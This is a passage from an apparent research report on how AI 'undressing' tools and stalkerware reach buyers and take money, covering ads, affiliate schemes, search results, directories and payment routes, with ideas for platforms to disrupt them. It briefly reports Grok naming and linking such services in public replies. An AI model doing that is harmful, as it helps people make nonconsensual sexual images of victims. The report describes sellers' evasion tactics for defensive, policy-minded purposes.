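| Undressing advertisements found during the year | 2025, to early December | More than 25,000 | Indicator |
| Undressing advertisements found during the year | 2026, to early September | At least 11,000 | Mantzarlis |
| Undressing advertisements placed through one agency | Several months to July 2026 | About 7,600 | The News International |
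| Advertisements matched to a network of 444 linked apps | January to November 2026 | More than 84,000 | Office of Senator Wyden |

The first two rows are the most comparable because both counts come from Indicator, which Mantzarlis writes for. Indicator's counts average about 108 advertisements a day for late 2025 and about 45 a day for 2026. The drop could mean that Meta's measures had some effect, but both figures are minimums and depend on which tools the researchers knew about and how hard they looked. AI Forensics counted more advertisements because it started from a network of connected apps, and some of those advertisements may have promoted the apps' harmless functions. The counts may also overlap, so adding them together could count some advertisements twice.

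It is safer to conclude that Meta's measures did not stop the advertising. Thousands of advertisements still got through a year later. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) reports that more than 300 advertisements in 2026 contained child sexual abuse material, in most cases a photo of a child altered with AI.

### How many customers advertisements bring

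Advertisements bring a small share of visitors to the largest undressing websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that display advertisements, such as banners and videos, brought 2.7 percent of visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Paid search results, which stalkerware sellers used on Google, seem to have brought only 1,406 of the 161 million visits. About 855,000 visits, or 0.5 percent, came from Facebook and Instagram, including visits from unpaid posts.

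If visits are a fair guide to customers, *s* for Meta's advertisements in the earlier model would therefore be at most about 0.005 for these sites, and losing all the advertisements would hardly matter in the short run. The true share may be higher, because more than half of the visits came from people who went directly to the sites, and some of them may have first discovered the sites through an advertisement.

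Apps probably depend on advertising much more than websites do. Of the 332 abusive advertisements that the Tech Transparency Project identified, 298 led to AI image or video apps in Apple's or Google's store, according to Senator Wyden's office. Website traffic figures don't include customers who reach apps this way. New, unknown tools also need advertising more than established sites do. Some of the customers that advertising brings, such as curious teenagers, would not have found the tools otherwise.

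### How an affiliate programme works

An affiliate programme lets a site pay for promotion only after it has made a sale:

1. The promoter joins the programme and receives a link containing a personal code.
2. The promoter puts the link in a video, a social media post or an article ranking the "best" tools.
3. When someone follows the link, the site's tracking software records the code.
4. If that person buys something, the software credits the promoter with a share of the payment.
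5. The site pays out the promoter's earnings, for example every week.

Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had an affiliate programme. One offered 25 percent of revenue, two offered 30 percent, two 40 percent and one 50 percent, while the other two did not disclose their rates. At least three paid in cryptocurrency. Five of the 20 sites gave any user two or three free images for bringing in a new user. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found TikTok accounts promoting tools in return for free credits. These rewards give even customers without a large audience or any interest in running a business a reason to advertise.

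Suppose a promoter posts a video about a site that charges $16 a month, the average for the single-price sites in the study, and pays 40 percent commission. If 2,000 people follow the link and one in 50 subscribes, the 40 subscriptions bring in $640, of which the promoter earns $256 and the site keeps $384. The promoter would earn $160 at the lowest disclosed rate and $320 at the highest. If half the subscribers stayed for a second month and the programme paid on renewals, the promoter would earn another $128 at the 40 percent rate without further work.

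A site pays promoters only when someone subscribes, so it can recruit hundreds of them without risking much money. It also loses no money when a platform deletes a video that brought in no subscribers.

One site claims to have paid out more than $2.6 million in commission, at rates of up to 40 percent. If that is true, promoters brought it at least $6.5 million in sales. The site has a reason to exaggerate, because it uses the claim to attract more promoters, but even a tenth of that commission would be a serious incentive.

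Some stalkerware sellers have also recruited affiliates, but there seem to be no comparable figures for their rates or earnings. The 2022 stalkerware study by Gibson and colleagues focused on advertising inside apps, in-app payments and outside websites. A stalkerware promoter could probably earn more per customer, since surveillance subscriptions tend to last. At a 40 percent commission, a customer who paid $30 a month for six months would earn the promoter $72, while someone who bought one month of an undressing site for $16 would earn them $6.40. Undressing sites therefore have a greater need for promoters who can reach many people cheaply, which may help explain the mass posting on social media.

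### Identity checks on advertisers

Meta could require every advertiser to prove its identity. Running 170 business accounts would then be harder, because each would need a different name and documents. But this requirement would not have stopped the 7,600 advertisements that the Tech Transparency Project found in July 2026. Meta already knew who was placing them, because they came through GatherOne, a Beijing agency it had authorised to place advertisements for Chinese companies.

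Advertisers may be able to evade account bans by working through an agency. *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit over scam advertisements on Meta's platforms, alleges that some of Meta's business partners helped scammers rent accounts with clean records. A scammer who lost one account could rent another. The same service would be just as useful to the operators of undressing tools.

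Meta would therefore need to check the agency's client and hold the agency responsible for what the client advertises. AdNews' *Ads for child sexual exploitation reportedly ran across Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes GatherOne as one of Meta's largest advertising partners in China. Such an agency could hardly replace its access to Facebook and Instagram, so the threat of losing that access would give it a strong reason to screen clients. Meta has more than 2,000 business partners, according to the complaint, and a client rejected by one agency could try another, so the rule would have to cover every agency.

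Better identification will achieve little if Meta doesn't act on it. The repeat offenders that Mantzarlis found were already identifiable. Meta also earns money from each advertisement it accepts, so it has less reason to look closely.

### Reviewing the page behind the link

A reviewer who followed the links in the mild stalkerware advertisements of 2021 would have immediately seen pages that promoted spying. Checking linked pages would also catch an undressing site that advertises with an ordinary portrait. This check is harder to evade than a filter applied only to the advertisement, because the seller has to explain the product to customers somewhere.

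But a seller can change the page after approval or show reviewers a different version, as the operators of the disguised apps did. Meta would have to repeat the check while the advertisement was running, and follow the link as an ordinary user would. This should work well against careless sellers and less well against organised ones, though organised sellers would still have the extra work of maintaining a convincing second product.

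### Action against affiliate programmes

Closing one affiliate programme in the spam trade could disrupt many shops, but undressing sites often run their own programmes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that at least one site used tracking software made for ordinary online shops. The software company could close that site's account, but the site could switch to another supplier or write a simple tracker itself. Sites that pay promoters in cryptocurrency can also do so without a bank.

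Social media companies are in a better position, because promoters need an audience and their links have to lead to the tool. Between December 2025 and March 2026 the Institute found 5,745 direct links to commercial undressing sites in posts on X, and 82 percent of them led to just two sites. X could have disabled most of the links at once by blocking those two sites, no matter who had posted the links. The operators could register new domains, but promoters would earn no commission from links in old posts and videos until they replaced them.

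## Search engines and directories

A buyer who has seen no advertisement and follows no promoter can still find an undressing tool by typing a description of it into a search engine. The results may include the tools' own websites, as well as directories, which are sites or articles that list and rank tools and link to them, often for commission.

### How a buyer finds a tool

For its 2026 study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms related to undressing apps. All three returned links to such tools on the first page, and articles promoting particular tools were among the top results. The articles came from niche publications about technology, pornography or deepfakes, and sometimes from unrelated websites, including one about crochet.

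Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025) describes the same route. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, ran a Google search and found directories among the first results. It then tried the ten tools at the top of those directories on AI-generated pictures. The directories weren't wholly reliable, as one of the ten tools was a general photo editor that returned an error when Offlimits asked for nudity, though it would edit the picture to show the woman in underwear.

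A buyer needs only one site that works, so they don't have to read many directories. Gibson and colleagues started with lists from non-profits and stopped finding new sites after three ranking articles. Those articles didn't cover the whole trade, since the Institute later counted many more sites under a broader definition. Directories probably keep promoting the same few sites.

Videos also lead people to undressing tools. YouTube sent 1.82 million visits to the ten busiest undressing sites between December 2025 and February 2026, more than any other social platform the Institute measured. Some videos the Institute found promoted particular tools or explained how to get discount codes. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for Graphika, Patane identified 25 YouTube channels that offered such codes or showed viewers how to install modified apps. The discount videos sent people to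 ordinary coupon websites, where the offer often linked straight to the tool. Promoters also use link pages, which collect several links at one address that fits in a social media profile.

Chatbots could replace search engines for finding undressing tools, but most seem less helpful to buyers. The Institute asked six of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for a list of undressing apps, and all six refused. But Patane saw Grok name and link to such services in public replies on X to users who had asked which app had made a picture or which was best. A refusal to one direct question is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will always refuse.

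### Stalkerware in unpaid results

Searches by Chatterjee and colleagues showed that stalkers could use search engines in much the same way. Google's August 2020 ban covered only advertisements, so a stalkerware company's website, or a blog post explaining how to read a wife's messages, could still appear among the unpaid results.

Google and Microsoft may also have ranked such pages lower. But there seems to be no public test comparing stalkerware results before and after any such change, so we don't know how hard search companies tried or whether it worked. The history of stalkerware therefore tells us little about what they could do about undressing tools, and their treatment of fake sexual images is a better guide.

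### What Google promised

In January 2024, NBC News searched for many famous women's names together with a common word for AI fakes, with safe-search filters turned off. The first pictures that Google and other leading search engines displayed were fake sexual images.

By May 2024, Google had begun to demote websites that specialised in deepfake porn. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes SimilarWeb figures reported by Bloomberg. In the first ten days of May, US desktop traffic from search engines to MrDeepfakes, then the largest of these sites, was 21 percent below its average for the previous six months. For the second-largest site, it was 25 percent below. Such measurements are rare, but these cover only ten days, and traffic to both sites may have been changing for other reasons.

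Google explained its approach in July 2024. Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, described three main changes:

- When a person succeeded in having a fake explicit image of herself removed from the results, Google would look for duplicates and try to filter explicit results from similar searches about her.
- When someone searched for fakes of a named person, Google would try to show news articles and other non-explicit pages instead. Higham wrote that that year's changes had cut exposure to explicit images in such searches by more than 70 percent.
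- Google would demote a whole site if it had removed many of the site's pages for containing fake explicit images.

The Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women, later wrote that Google had pledged in 2024 to remove links to undressing tools "at scale" or push them far down in search results. In the post itself, Higham promised action against the images and the sites that display them, but didn't mention the tools.

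This difference matters because of how Google identifies a bad site. A victim who finds her picture on an image-sharing site can ask Google to remove the page, and each successful request counts against the site. An undressing site gives the picture to the customer and usually has no public page showing it, so the victim has nothing to report. The site could therefore produce a million fake images without any removal requests counting against it. *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) announced an easier way for victims to make requests, but it has the same limitation.

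Google has demoted sites for their business practices before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* reproduces an older passage from Google's documentation about sites with "exploitative removal practices". If Google processed many requests to remove personal information from such a site, it demoted the site's other pages and checked whether other sites had the same practices. A similar rule for undressing tools would need a trigger other than removal requests, such as what the site offers to do with an uploaded photo.

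### What the searches returned

Three groups tested search results in 2025, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

The first test was part of *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), a study of 31 tools. Puglielli and Craanen, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, started with tools they already knew and used SimilarWeb to find sites with similar content, audiences and keywords. Together, the 31 sites had 20.7 million visits in May 2025, with 375 at the smallest and almost 4 million at the largest.

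Puglielli and Craanen then opened a new account in the UK and entered three common phrases into Google, Yahoo and Bing. They looked for results that led to a tool, either directly or through a link on a forum page. On Bing, the first result for all three phrases was a tool, and every result for one phrase led to a tool. Google and Yahoo varied more, but each put a tool first for at least one phrase. Every search returned at least one such result in the first 20.

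Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation that campaigns for a safer internet, reported a more encouraging finding. Its *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* ("Less visible, still searchable", 2025) compares the first 100 search results for a single phrase, a general term for fake sexual images, in February 2024 and October 2025. The researchers counted a result if its description indicated that the site had such images or tools for making them.

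A month later, *A year on* (Lai, 2025) reported a test by Internet Matters, a British child-safety organisation. The researchers searched for three phrases that describe undressing tools and counted the tools on the first page of results, ignoring advertisements. Their broadband provider's parental controls were on, and the search engines' own filters were set to moderate.

| Search | Google | Bing | Third search engine |
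|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalt Ansvar: term for fake images, February 2024 | 26 of 100 | 92 of 100 | DuckDuckGo: 65 of 100 |
| Digitalt Ansvar: same term, October 2025 | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 | DuckDuckGo: 0 of 100 |
| Lai: first phrase for tools, November 2025 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yahoo: 0 of 7 |
| Lai: second phrase for tools, November 2025 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Yahoo: 7 of 7 |
| Lai: third phrase for tools, November 2025 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yahoo: 2 of 7 |

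In October, Bing showed no offending results for a term describing the images, but in November, eight of its ten first-page results for one description of the tools were undressing sites. Microsoft had most likely cleaned up some searches and not others. Digitalt Ansvar had criticized the results for the first term in 2024, so Microsoft had good reason to start there.

The method may also explain part of the gap. Digitalt Ansvar's researchers judged each result by its description, without opening the site. They could have missed a tool that was described as a photo editor, or a directory that looked like an ordinary article.

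Lai's first search phrase returned only articles about undressing tools. A search company may have suppressed the tools for that phrase, or the press may have used it so often that news stories pushed them down the results. Either way, a buyer could reword the search and find the tools. A company that wants to keep these sites out of its results would have to identify the sites, because it can't predict every phrase.

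Most undressing sites shouldn't be hard to identify. Thirteen of the 31 domain names in Puglielli and Craanen's study contained the same telltale word, and to attract customers, the sites have to explain what they do. The general editors and face-swap sites that directories recommend are harder to identify, for the same reasons that app stores have trouble with them.

The Institute's searches for its 2026 study suggest that the problem persisted. The study doesn't give the number of results for each search engine, so we can't tell whether any of the three had improved.

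### How much traffic depends on search

The Institute's data on the ten busiest sites gives a rough idea of what delisting, or removing a page from search results altogether, could achieve. Of 161 million visits in three months, 52.5 percent were direct, meaning the visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. Another 25 percent came from unpaid search results and 16.1 percent from links on other websites. Unpaid search therefore accounted for about 13.4 million visits a month.

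The earlier formula, *s*(1 − *r*), gives a rough estimate of lost customers from these shares. If visits are a fair guide to customers, the share who arrive through search (*s*) is 0.25. The site then loses about 6 percent of its customers if three quarters of those people find it anyway, and about 19 percent if only a quarter do.

The true value of *s* may be higher. Suppose a man finds a site through Google in January, bookmarks it and returns four times. SimilarWeb would record one visit from search and four direct visits, although he would never have come without the search engine. For an upper estimate, we can assume that all direct visitors first found the site through the other routes, in the same proportions as current non-direct visits. Search accounts for 53 percent of those visits, so *s* would be 0.53.

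Closing referrals as well would raise *s* from 0.25 to 0.41 without any adjustment for direct visits.

| Fraction who find another way (*r*) | Loss if search closes (*s* = 0.25) | Loss if search closes, with direct visits reassigned (*s* = 0.53) | Loss if search and referrals close (*s* = 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 40% | 31% |

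Repeat customers would delay the larger loss. The higher estimate may also be too high, because some direct visitors will have heard about the site from a friend or copied its address from a video.

There's an error in the other direction too. Many people type a website's name into Google instead of its full address, and SimilarWeb counts this as search traffic. People who already know an undressing site's name could probably guess its address if it disappeared from the results, so for them *r* is close to 1.

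The average *r* is unknown, but *r* is probably much lower for people who search out of curiosity and don't know the name of any tool. These people are also the most likely to be new customers, on whom undressing sites depend. A 13 percent fall in visits could therefore mean a larger fall in sales, though nobody has published the sales data to confirm this.

### Delisting, demotion, warnings and suggestions

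A search engine crawls the web by following links and stores copies of the pages it finds in an index. When someone searches, it ranks the matching pages. The company that runs it can delist or demote a page, place a warning above the results, or stop suggesting searches as people type.

Ranking sites lower in search results mainly affects people who give up early. Digitalt Ansvar found that Google returned slightly more offending results in October 2025 than in February 2024, but ranked them considerably lower. Someone who reads only the first page won't see a site in 60th place, but a patient searcher can still find it. Seven of the ten sites dedicated to fake sexual images in Digitalt Ansvar's 2024 results appeared again in 2025.

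Demoted sites can still get much of their traffic from search. SimilarWeb estimates that in September, search engines supplied between 43 and 83 percent of visits to the specialised sites that Digitalt Ansvar found in 2025. Demotion may still have reduced the number of visits, because search's share can stay high even as search visits fall. If 70 of every 100 visits came from search and demotion halved those 70, search would still account for 35 of the remaining 65, or 54 percent.

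The traffic figures from May 2024 suggest that demotion had a modest effect. The second-largest image site lost 25 percent of its visits from search. If an undressing site that gets a quarter of its visits from search lost the same share of them, its total visits would fall by about 6 percent, assuming none of the lost visitors found another way to the site. Complete delisting could remove up to four times as many visits.

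Digitalt Ansvar therefore recommends that search engines delist sites that openly offer fake sexual images or tools for making them. If this is technically or legally impossible, it wants them to demote the sites sharply and perhaps add warnings. In 2024 it complained about Google to the Danish regulator, which passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart.

Delisting is most useful if all the main search engines do it. By some estimates, Google handles 80 to 90 percent of searches, so the clean results that Digitalt Ansvar found on Bing and DuckDuckGo would have affected relatively few people. But if only Google delisted the tools, a buyer could switch to another search engine in seconds.

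Search companies also need to check that old results have disappeared. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that traces of sites with fake sexual images remained in search engines after authorities seized the sites. Even when the link is dead, the search result may still connect a woman's name with sexual content.

Warnings have the advantage of leaving every page available. A warning that making these images may be a crime could deter a teenager who thinks of it as a joke, and a warning could also direct a victim to help. It would probably do little to stop a man who already knows he is doing wrong. Nobody seems to have published a test of warnings on searches for undressing tools, so these effects are guesses.

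Autocomplete is the easiest feature to change, because removing a suggestion doesn't hide any page. The Tech Transparency Project's test of suggestions in the app stores seems to have no equivalent for web search, but Ofcom has examined a related trade, the sale of items for committing fraud. Its *Online content for use in the commission of fraud* reports that search engines' ranking and recommender systems risked directing people to sellers. For some search terms, all the results Ofcom classified were likely to be prohibited content.

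Blocking search suggestions would work best on people who don't know what to search for. It would make little difference to someone who can type a description of the tool and find eight undressing sites on the first page. So it makes sense as an addition to delisting but would be a poor substitute for it.

### Who runs the directories

Delisting undressing tools would achieve much less if directories of them stayed in the search results. A buyer who couldn't find one site would open an article listing ten others and use one of those, leaving the victim no better off.

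Directories also help buyers find new tools when old ones close. The Institute found that articles ranking Telegram bots were often updated as Telegram removed bots. So a directory can weaken almost any action against individual tools.

There is little evidence about who owns these directories. Patane thinks affiliate marketers are probably behind several kinds of promotional page. Some had planted PDF files on the websites of dozens of universities and government agencies, including Harvard Business School and state agencies in California and New York. Search engines tend to treat such websites as trustworthy, so the files appeared in Google's results. Each file repeated search terms and had a button linking to a promoted service.

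Other promoters used AI to write the articles. Between 18 February and 18 March 2026, Patane found 54 public chats on Blackbox.ai, an AI platform, in which someone had asked for promotional articles that were "ready to rank on Google". Twenty-two promoted the same undressing service. Some requests were for articles about teenage safety or whether the service was legal, but the finished articles still linked to it. Someone who was worried about the service and looking for advice could therefore have ended up on its site.

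More than 80 percent of the 54 chats also linked to a single link-page profile that promoted four AI companion or adult sites, so one person or group probably made most of the chats. Patane couldn't tell whether the chats were meant to be public, but the finished articles appeared in Google's results.

People would do this for the commission, since an article costs almost nothing to produce with AI and can keep earning money for as long as it ranks well. Some directories may also charge tool operators for a listing or sell ordinary advertising, but there are no published accounts to confirm this.

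It's also unclear how many customers directories bring. The ten busiest sites received about 26 million visits through referrals in three months, but those include visits from forums, pornography sites and other websites, and possibly from the operators' own spare domains. If half came from directories, *s* for directories alone would be about 0.08. Directories could matter more than that, because a person may read about a tool in a directory and then search for its name. Nobody seems to have counted the directories, identified most of their owners or measured what happens when one disappears.

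### Who could act against directories

Search companies are in the best position to act, because a directory without readers earns no commission. Google may not even need a new rule. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced policies against three practices that manipulate search rankings:

- buying an expired domain to take advantage of its old reputation;
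- producing pages on a large scale mainly to rank well;
- publishing unrelated material on a respected website to benefit from that website's standing.

An article about undressing tools on a crochet site could break the first or third policy, depending on how it got there. A batch of near-identical AI-written articles could break the second. Google could remove such pages as spam without deciding whether the tools they promote are illegal. Despite these policies, researchers were still finding such pages in the results in 2025 and 2026.

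The websites' owners can help in some cases. A university that learns of a planted PDF has good reason to delete it, and should also fix the weakness that let someone upload it. The same is true of a hobby site whose owner didn't agree to the article. But an owner who sold the space or wrote the article for commission has a reason to keep it.

Web hosts have less influence over a directory than over a tool. A directory is only text and links, so its owner can copy it to another host quickly and cheaply. YouTube, coupon sites and companies that provide link pages have more influence, because promoters who moved to another service would lose their audience or their place in search results. YouTube's rules already prohibit links to sexually explicit sites, but the Institute easily found videos that broke them.

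Affiliate programmes could in principle refuse to pay for customers who come through spam. But undressing sites often run their own programmes, and spam brings them sales.

### New domains, news and messaging apps

Undressing sites can respond to delisting by moving to new domains. Puglielli and Craanen cite an app that the British MP Maria Miller called to ban in 2021. The original no longer works, but an identical replacement does. Other new tools use the names of closed ones in their advertising to attract people still searching for them.

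A new domain costs little, but a good position in search results is harder to replace. Digitalt Ansvar explains that a page's rank depends partly on how many other sites link to it and how good those sites are. A new domain has few links, so delisting can work even if the seller keeps changing domains, as long as the search company finds each new one before it rises in the results. If a domain needed a month to reach the first page, a search company that checked every two weeks would usually catch it in time, but one that waited for a journalist's report might not.

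Directories reduce this advantage because their links could help a new domain rank, as well as send it customers. This is another reason to remove the directories and the tools together. A search company could also automatically compare new sites with those it has already delisted, looking for the kinds of matches the Institute used to group sites by operator.

A more serious objection is that delisting could remove news reports, research and advice for victims. These pages use the same words as the tools and directories, so a keyword filter would block both. Google made this mistake with stalkerware when it blocked advertisements from anti-spyware companies. Hiding all results for a phrase would be worse, because a parent who had heard it from a child would find nothing.

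A search company can avoid most of this harm by delisting particular websites and checking what each page does. A directory recommends tools and links to them, often with a code that earns commission, while a news report may name a tool but doesn't need to link to it. Lai's first phrase shows that a results page can leave out the tools and still be full of articles about them. Delisting then makes support easier to find, because the tools no longer take the top places.

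False complaints are another risk. In mid-2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that people had used fraudulent copyright notices to remove news articles from Google. *Press Gazette*, a British publication about journalism, had lost content this way for the second time. The operator of an undressing site could try this against a reporter who exposed it. Search companies should therefore have a person review complaints about news and support sites, tell the publisher before or soon after removing anything, and offer a quick appeal.

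News coverage can also advertise the tools it criticises. Puglielli and Craanen report that Google searches for the app Miller had named, and for similar products, rose after she called for a ban. In October 2025, the main domain of one of the tools the press mentions most often had 1.98 million visits, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. That was more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The coverage may not have caused the increase, since popular tools also attract more reporting. Still, a journalist can usually describe the trade without naming a tool that readers could use.

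Delisting would lead some customers to move to messaging apps. The undressing bots on Telegram need no website, so delisting websites wouldn't affect them directly. Telegram sent only about 248,000 visits to the ten busiest sites in three months, or 0.15 percent of the total, but this doesn't measure how many people use the bots, because people can use them without leaving Telegram.

Search engines also help people find these bots. The Institute found that articles that rank the bots often appeared high in search results, so delisting directories would make the bots harder to find for anyone who didn't already use Telegram for this purpose. Delisting would have less effect on people who search within Telegram, where the Institute found channels devoted to lists of undressing sites and bots. Only Telegram can remove those channels from its search, and a 2024 investigation by *Wired* found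 that it seemed to remove undressing bots only after the media alerted it.

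## Payment, hosting and sign-in services

The operator of an undressing tool has to collect payments, keep a website online and recognise returning customers, however they first found the tool. Other companies usually do part of this work and could refuse to. Stalkerware sellers also need payment and hosting companies, some of which have rules against serving them.

### How a card payment reaches the seller

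A card payment usually passes through four companies:

1. The buyer enters a card number on a checkout page, which a payment processor runs for the seller.
2. The processor sends the request to the seller's bank.
3. The seller's bank sends it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the buyer's bank.
4. The buyer's bank approves or declines the payment. If it approves, the money travels back to the seller's bank, which pays the seller.

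The processor can close the seller's account, and the seller's bank can end its contract. The card network seldom deals with the seller directly, but it can fine the seller's bank, which gives the bank a strong reason to drop the seller. The buyer's bank can decline a payment, though it may see only a company name and a code for the type of business.

PayPal, Stripe and Square combine several of these steps. They sign up small businesses online and deal with the banks for them, so a seller can start taking payments much sooner than the spam sellers, who waited days or weeks for a merchant account. This helps honest businesses, but it may also let a banned seller open a new account and quickly resume selling.

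### What the code of stalkerware apps contains

Gibson and colleagues searched their collection of 6,432 stalkerware apps for 22 payment-related words and removed false matches by hand.

| Name in the code | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 669 | 10.4% |
| Mastercard | 608 | 9.5% |
| Square | 574 | 8.9% |
| PayPal | 557 | 8.7% |
| Any cryptocurrency | 9 | 0.1% |
| Stripe | 5 | 0.1% |

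The researchers collected these apps between July 2020 and November 2021 and found almost no use of cryptocurrency, so most sellers probably still depended on ordinary payment companies at the time. They couldn't tell how many did, because their search missed payments that customers made on the seller's website before installing the app. They found no source of income for 2,116 of the apps, about a third.

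Evidence from outside the apps confirms that the search missed a lot. It found mentions of Stripe in only five apps, yet TheTruthSpy's operator took payments through Stripe. Partial card numbers in the leaked Struktura records also show that its customers paid by card.

Some sellers also earned money from advertisements inside their apps, and nearly all of it must have come through Google. Of the 1,738 apps with code for displaying advertisements, 1,720 used Google's AdMob advertising service, and 1,468 of those used no other advertising service. AdMob's terms already banned stalkerware, so Google could have cut off this income without a bank's help, though only 183 apps appeared to have no other source of income.

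### Whether sellers moved to other processors

Gibson and colleagues write in their summary that Google's 2020 rules caused stalkerware sellers to switch to other payment processors, but their data provide little support for this claim.

The researchers looked for the names of other payment companies in 59 apps taken at random from each of the groups they had used to study Google's billing code. American Express, Discover, PayPal, Square and Visa were rarer in the apps first seen after the rules, and only Mastercard was more common. If sellers had replaced Google's billing service with another processor inside the app, these names should have become more common. Businesses that accept Mastercard nearly always accept Visa too, so the opposite changes in those two names probably come from the small samples or the search method.

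Sellers may have moved their checkout pages to their own websites, where a search of the app would not find them. The word "subscription" became more common, which would fit this explanation, but the researchers say they could not determine the reason for the changes. The study is better evidence that many sellers stopped using Google's billing service than of what they used instead.

### How banned sellers returned to PayPal

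PayPal's rules prohibit payments for illegal activities and privacy violations, which covers stalkerware. PayPal enforced these rules badly, as its treatment of an app called HelloSpy showed in 2019. HelloSpy cost about €28 a month. Its website offered to expose unfaithful partners and pictured a man gripping the wrist of a woman with a bruised face.

In February, PayPal blocked the account of HelloSpy's maker after the news site Motherboard reported on it. But the German news site netzpolitik.org later found PayPal handling HelloSpy's payments again, for an account in a different company's name (Köver, *Paypal back to handling payments for an app that violent partners use*). PayPal blocked that account within hours of a request for comment. A few days later, the app was back on PayPal under yet another company name.

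PayPal could have found each new account by starting a purchase on HelloSpy's website, which was the same one as before. The app's name appeared on the payment page. A spokeswoman said PayPal reviewed flagged accounts, but she did not explain how it kept banned sellers from returning. She cited banking secrecy in Luxembourg, where PayPal holds its European licence, as a reason not to discuss individual accounts.

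The ban also covered only one product. The security researcher Cian Heasly found that HelloSpy's maker sold five other apps, and customers could still buy some of them through PayPal. About a dozen other stalkerware makers were also using PayPal, and many of their websites described the apps as tools for parents or employers.

The operator of TheTruthSpy took more trouble to hide. TechCrunch's *thetruthspy spyware found on 50000 android devices* identifies it as 1Byte, a company in Vietnam, and reports that it opened Stripe and PayPal accounts under false American identities, using fake US passports, Social Security numbers and other forged documents. It took in millions of dollars over several years. According to TechCrunch's *A new security flaw in TheTruthSpy phone spyware is putting victims at risk*, 1Byte did this to get around card processors' restrictions on spyware.

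Those restrictions must have been an obstacle, or 1Byte would not have needed to forge passports. But a determined seller could still get past them for years. Stricter document checks might not have helped much, since the documents were fake. A test purchase works better because it traces the product to the account, whatever name the account is under.

### How undressing sites take payment

Undressing sites rely on cryptocurrency much more than stalkerware apps did. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined in July 2024, 17 accepted it and five accepted nothing else. Eight offered PayPal and seven took cards. A few took less common forms of payment, including one that accepted decorative items from video games.

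Four of the 17 sites gave a discount of 10 to 20 percent to customers who paid in cryptocurrency. This suggests that the operators preferred cryptocurrency but many customers needed encouragement to use it.

An automated scan of 181 sites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue appears to show the opposite, but it looked for names, logos and code and did not check whether customers could really pay by each method. It detected Square on 39 sites, Stripe on about 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14, but cryptocurrency on only 24. It missed cryptocurrency on sites that create a new payment address for each customer. The sample also included general image editors, which probably find it easier to open ordinary accounts.

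The Institute's researchers looked more closely at 28 of the busier sites and found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency companies. A customer who pays by card on such a site may see a familiar Visa checkout page, but the payment buys cryptocurrency, which then goes to the undressing site. The customer doesn't need to understand cryptocurrency or even know they have bought any.

This arrangement hides the seller from the card network and the banks, which may see only a purchase from a cryptocurrency company. But the seller still needs an intermediary to accept cards. Lakatos found that some undressing sites used the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Mercuryo for this, either directly or through another firm. To sell to the public by card, such companies need the card networks, so Visa and Mastercard could require them to find out who receives the money. The networks could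 enforce this with test purchases, as brand owners did against the spam sellers.

People can also pay with Telegram Stars, a currency that they buy inside the messaging app and spend there on digital goods and services, including images from undressing bots. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars too. Users can buy them through Apple's App Store or Google Play, so they never have to give their card details to an undressing bot, which probably makes the purchase feel safer.

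When Apple and Google sell Stars, they help fund the kind of images they ban from apps in their stores. They probably can't see what a user later spends the Stars on. Telegram can, because the payment goes to a bot on its service. It could freeze a bot's Stars before the operator withdraws them. This would hurt the operator more than deleting the bot, which the operator can replace in minutes. Apple and Google could make such freezes a condition of selling Stars in their stores.

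One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to take payments for it. These "dealers" received money from customers through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo, Cash App and Revolut, and presumably kept a share before passing on the rest. The site advertised dealer earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The payments would look like transfers between private individuals, but the payment services should be able to detect a dealer who receives many small sums from strangers and regularly forwards most of the money.

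### How many buyers give up when cards stop working

There seems to be no published study of what happened to an undressing site's sales after it lost card payments. The closest evidence comes from "booters", services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Like undressing sites, they sell cheap subscriptions that let unskilled customers harm someone else.

*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 23 booters that took payment through PayPal. The researchers watched the booters' websites for about six weeks, then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them and looked for others. The average lifespan of an account fell from just over a week to three to four days. The share of time customers could not pay through PayPal rose from 20 to 63 percent.

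Seven of the 23 booters closed. The study had no comparison group, and booters often close anyway, so PayPal may not have caused all seven closures. But some operators publicly blamed PayPal. One wrote that the frozen accounts had forced the owners to pay for the servers with their own money.

Other booters tried to hide their accounts. Some sent customers to PayPal through a second website to hide where the customers had come from. Others made customers ask for payment instructions individually, which defeated the researchers' automated checks but also drove away people who wanted to buy at once. Most began accepting Bitcoin too. Many kept opening PayPal accounts even though they repeatedly lost the money in them, which suggests Bitcoin brought in much less.

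Hackers later obtained the database of vDOS, one of the most successful booters, which let researchers see what its customers did. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyses two years of its records, covering more than $597,000 in income and 915,000 attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a computer crime blog that had exposed the owners of vDOS, reports the main results.

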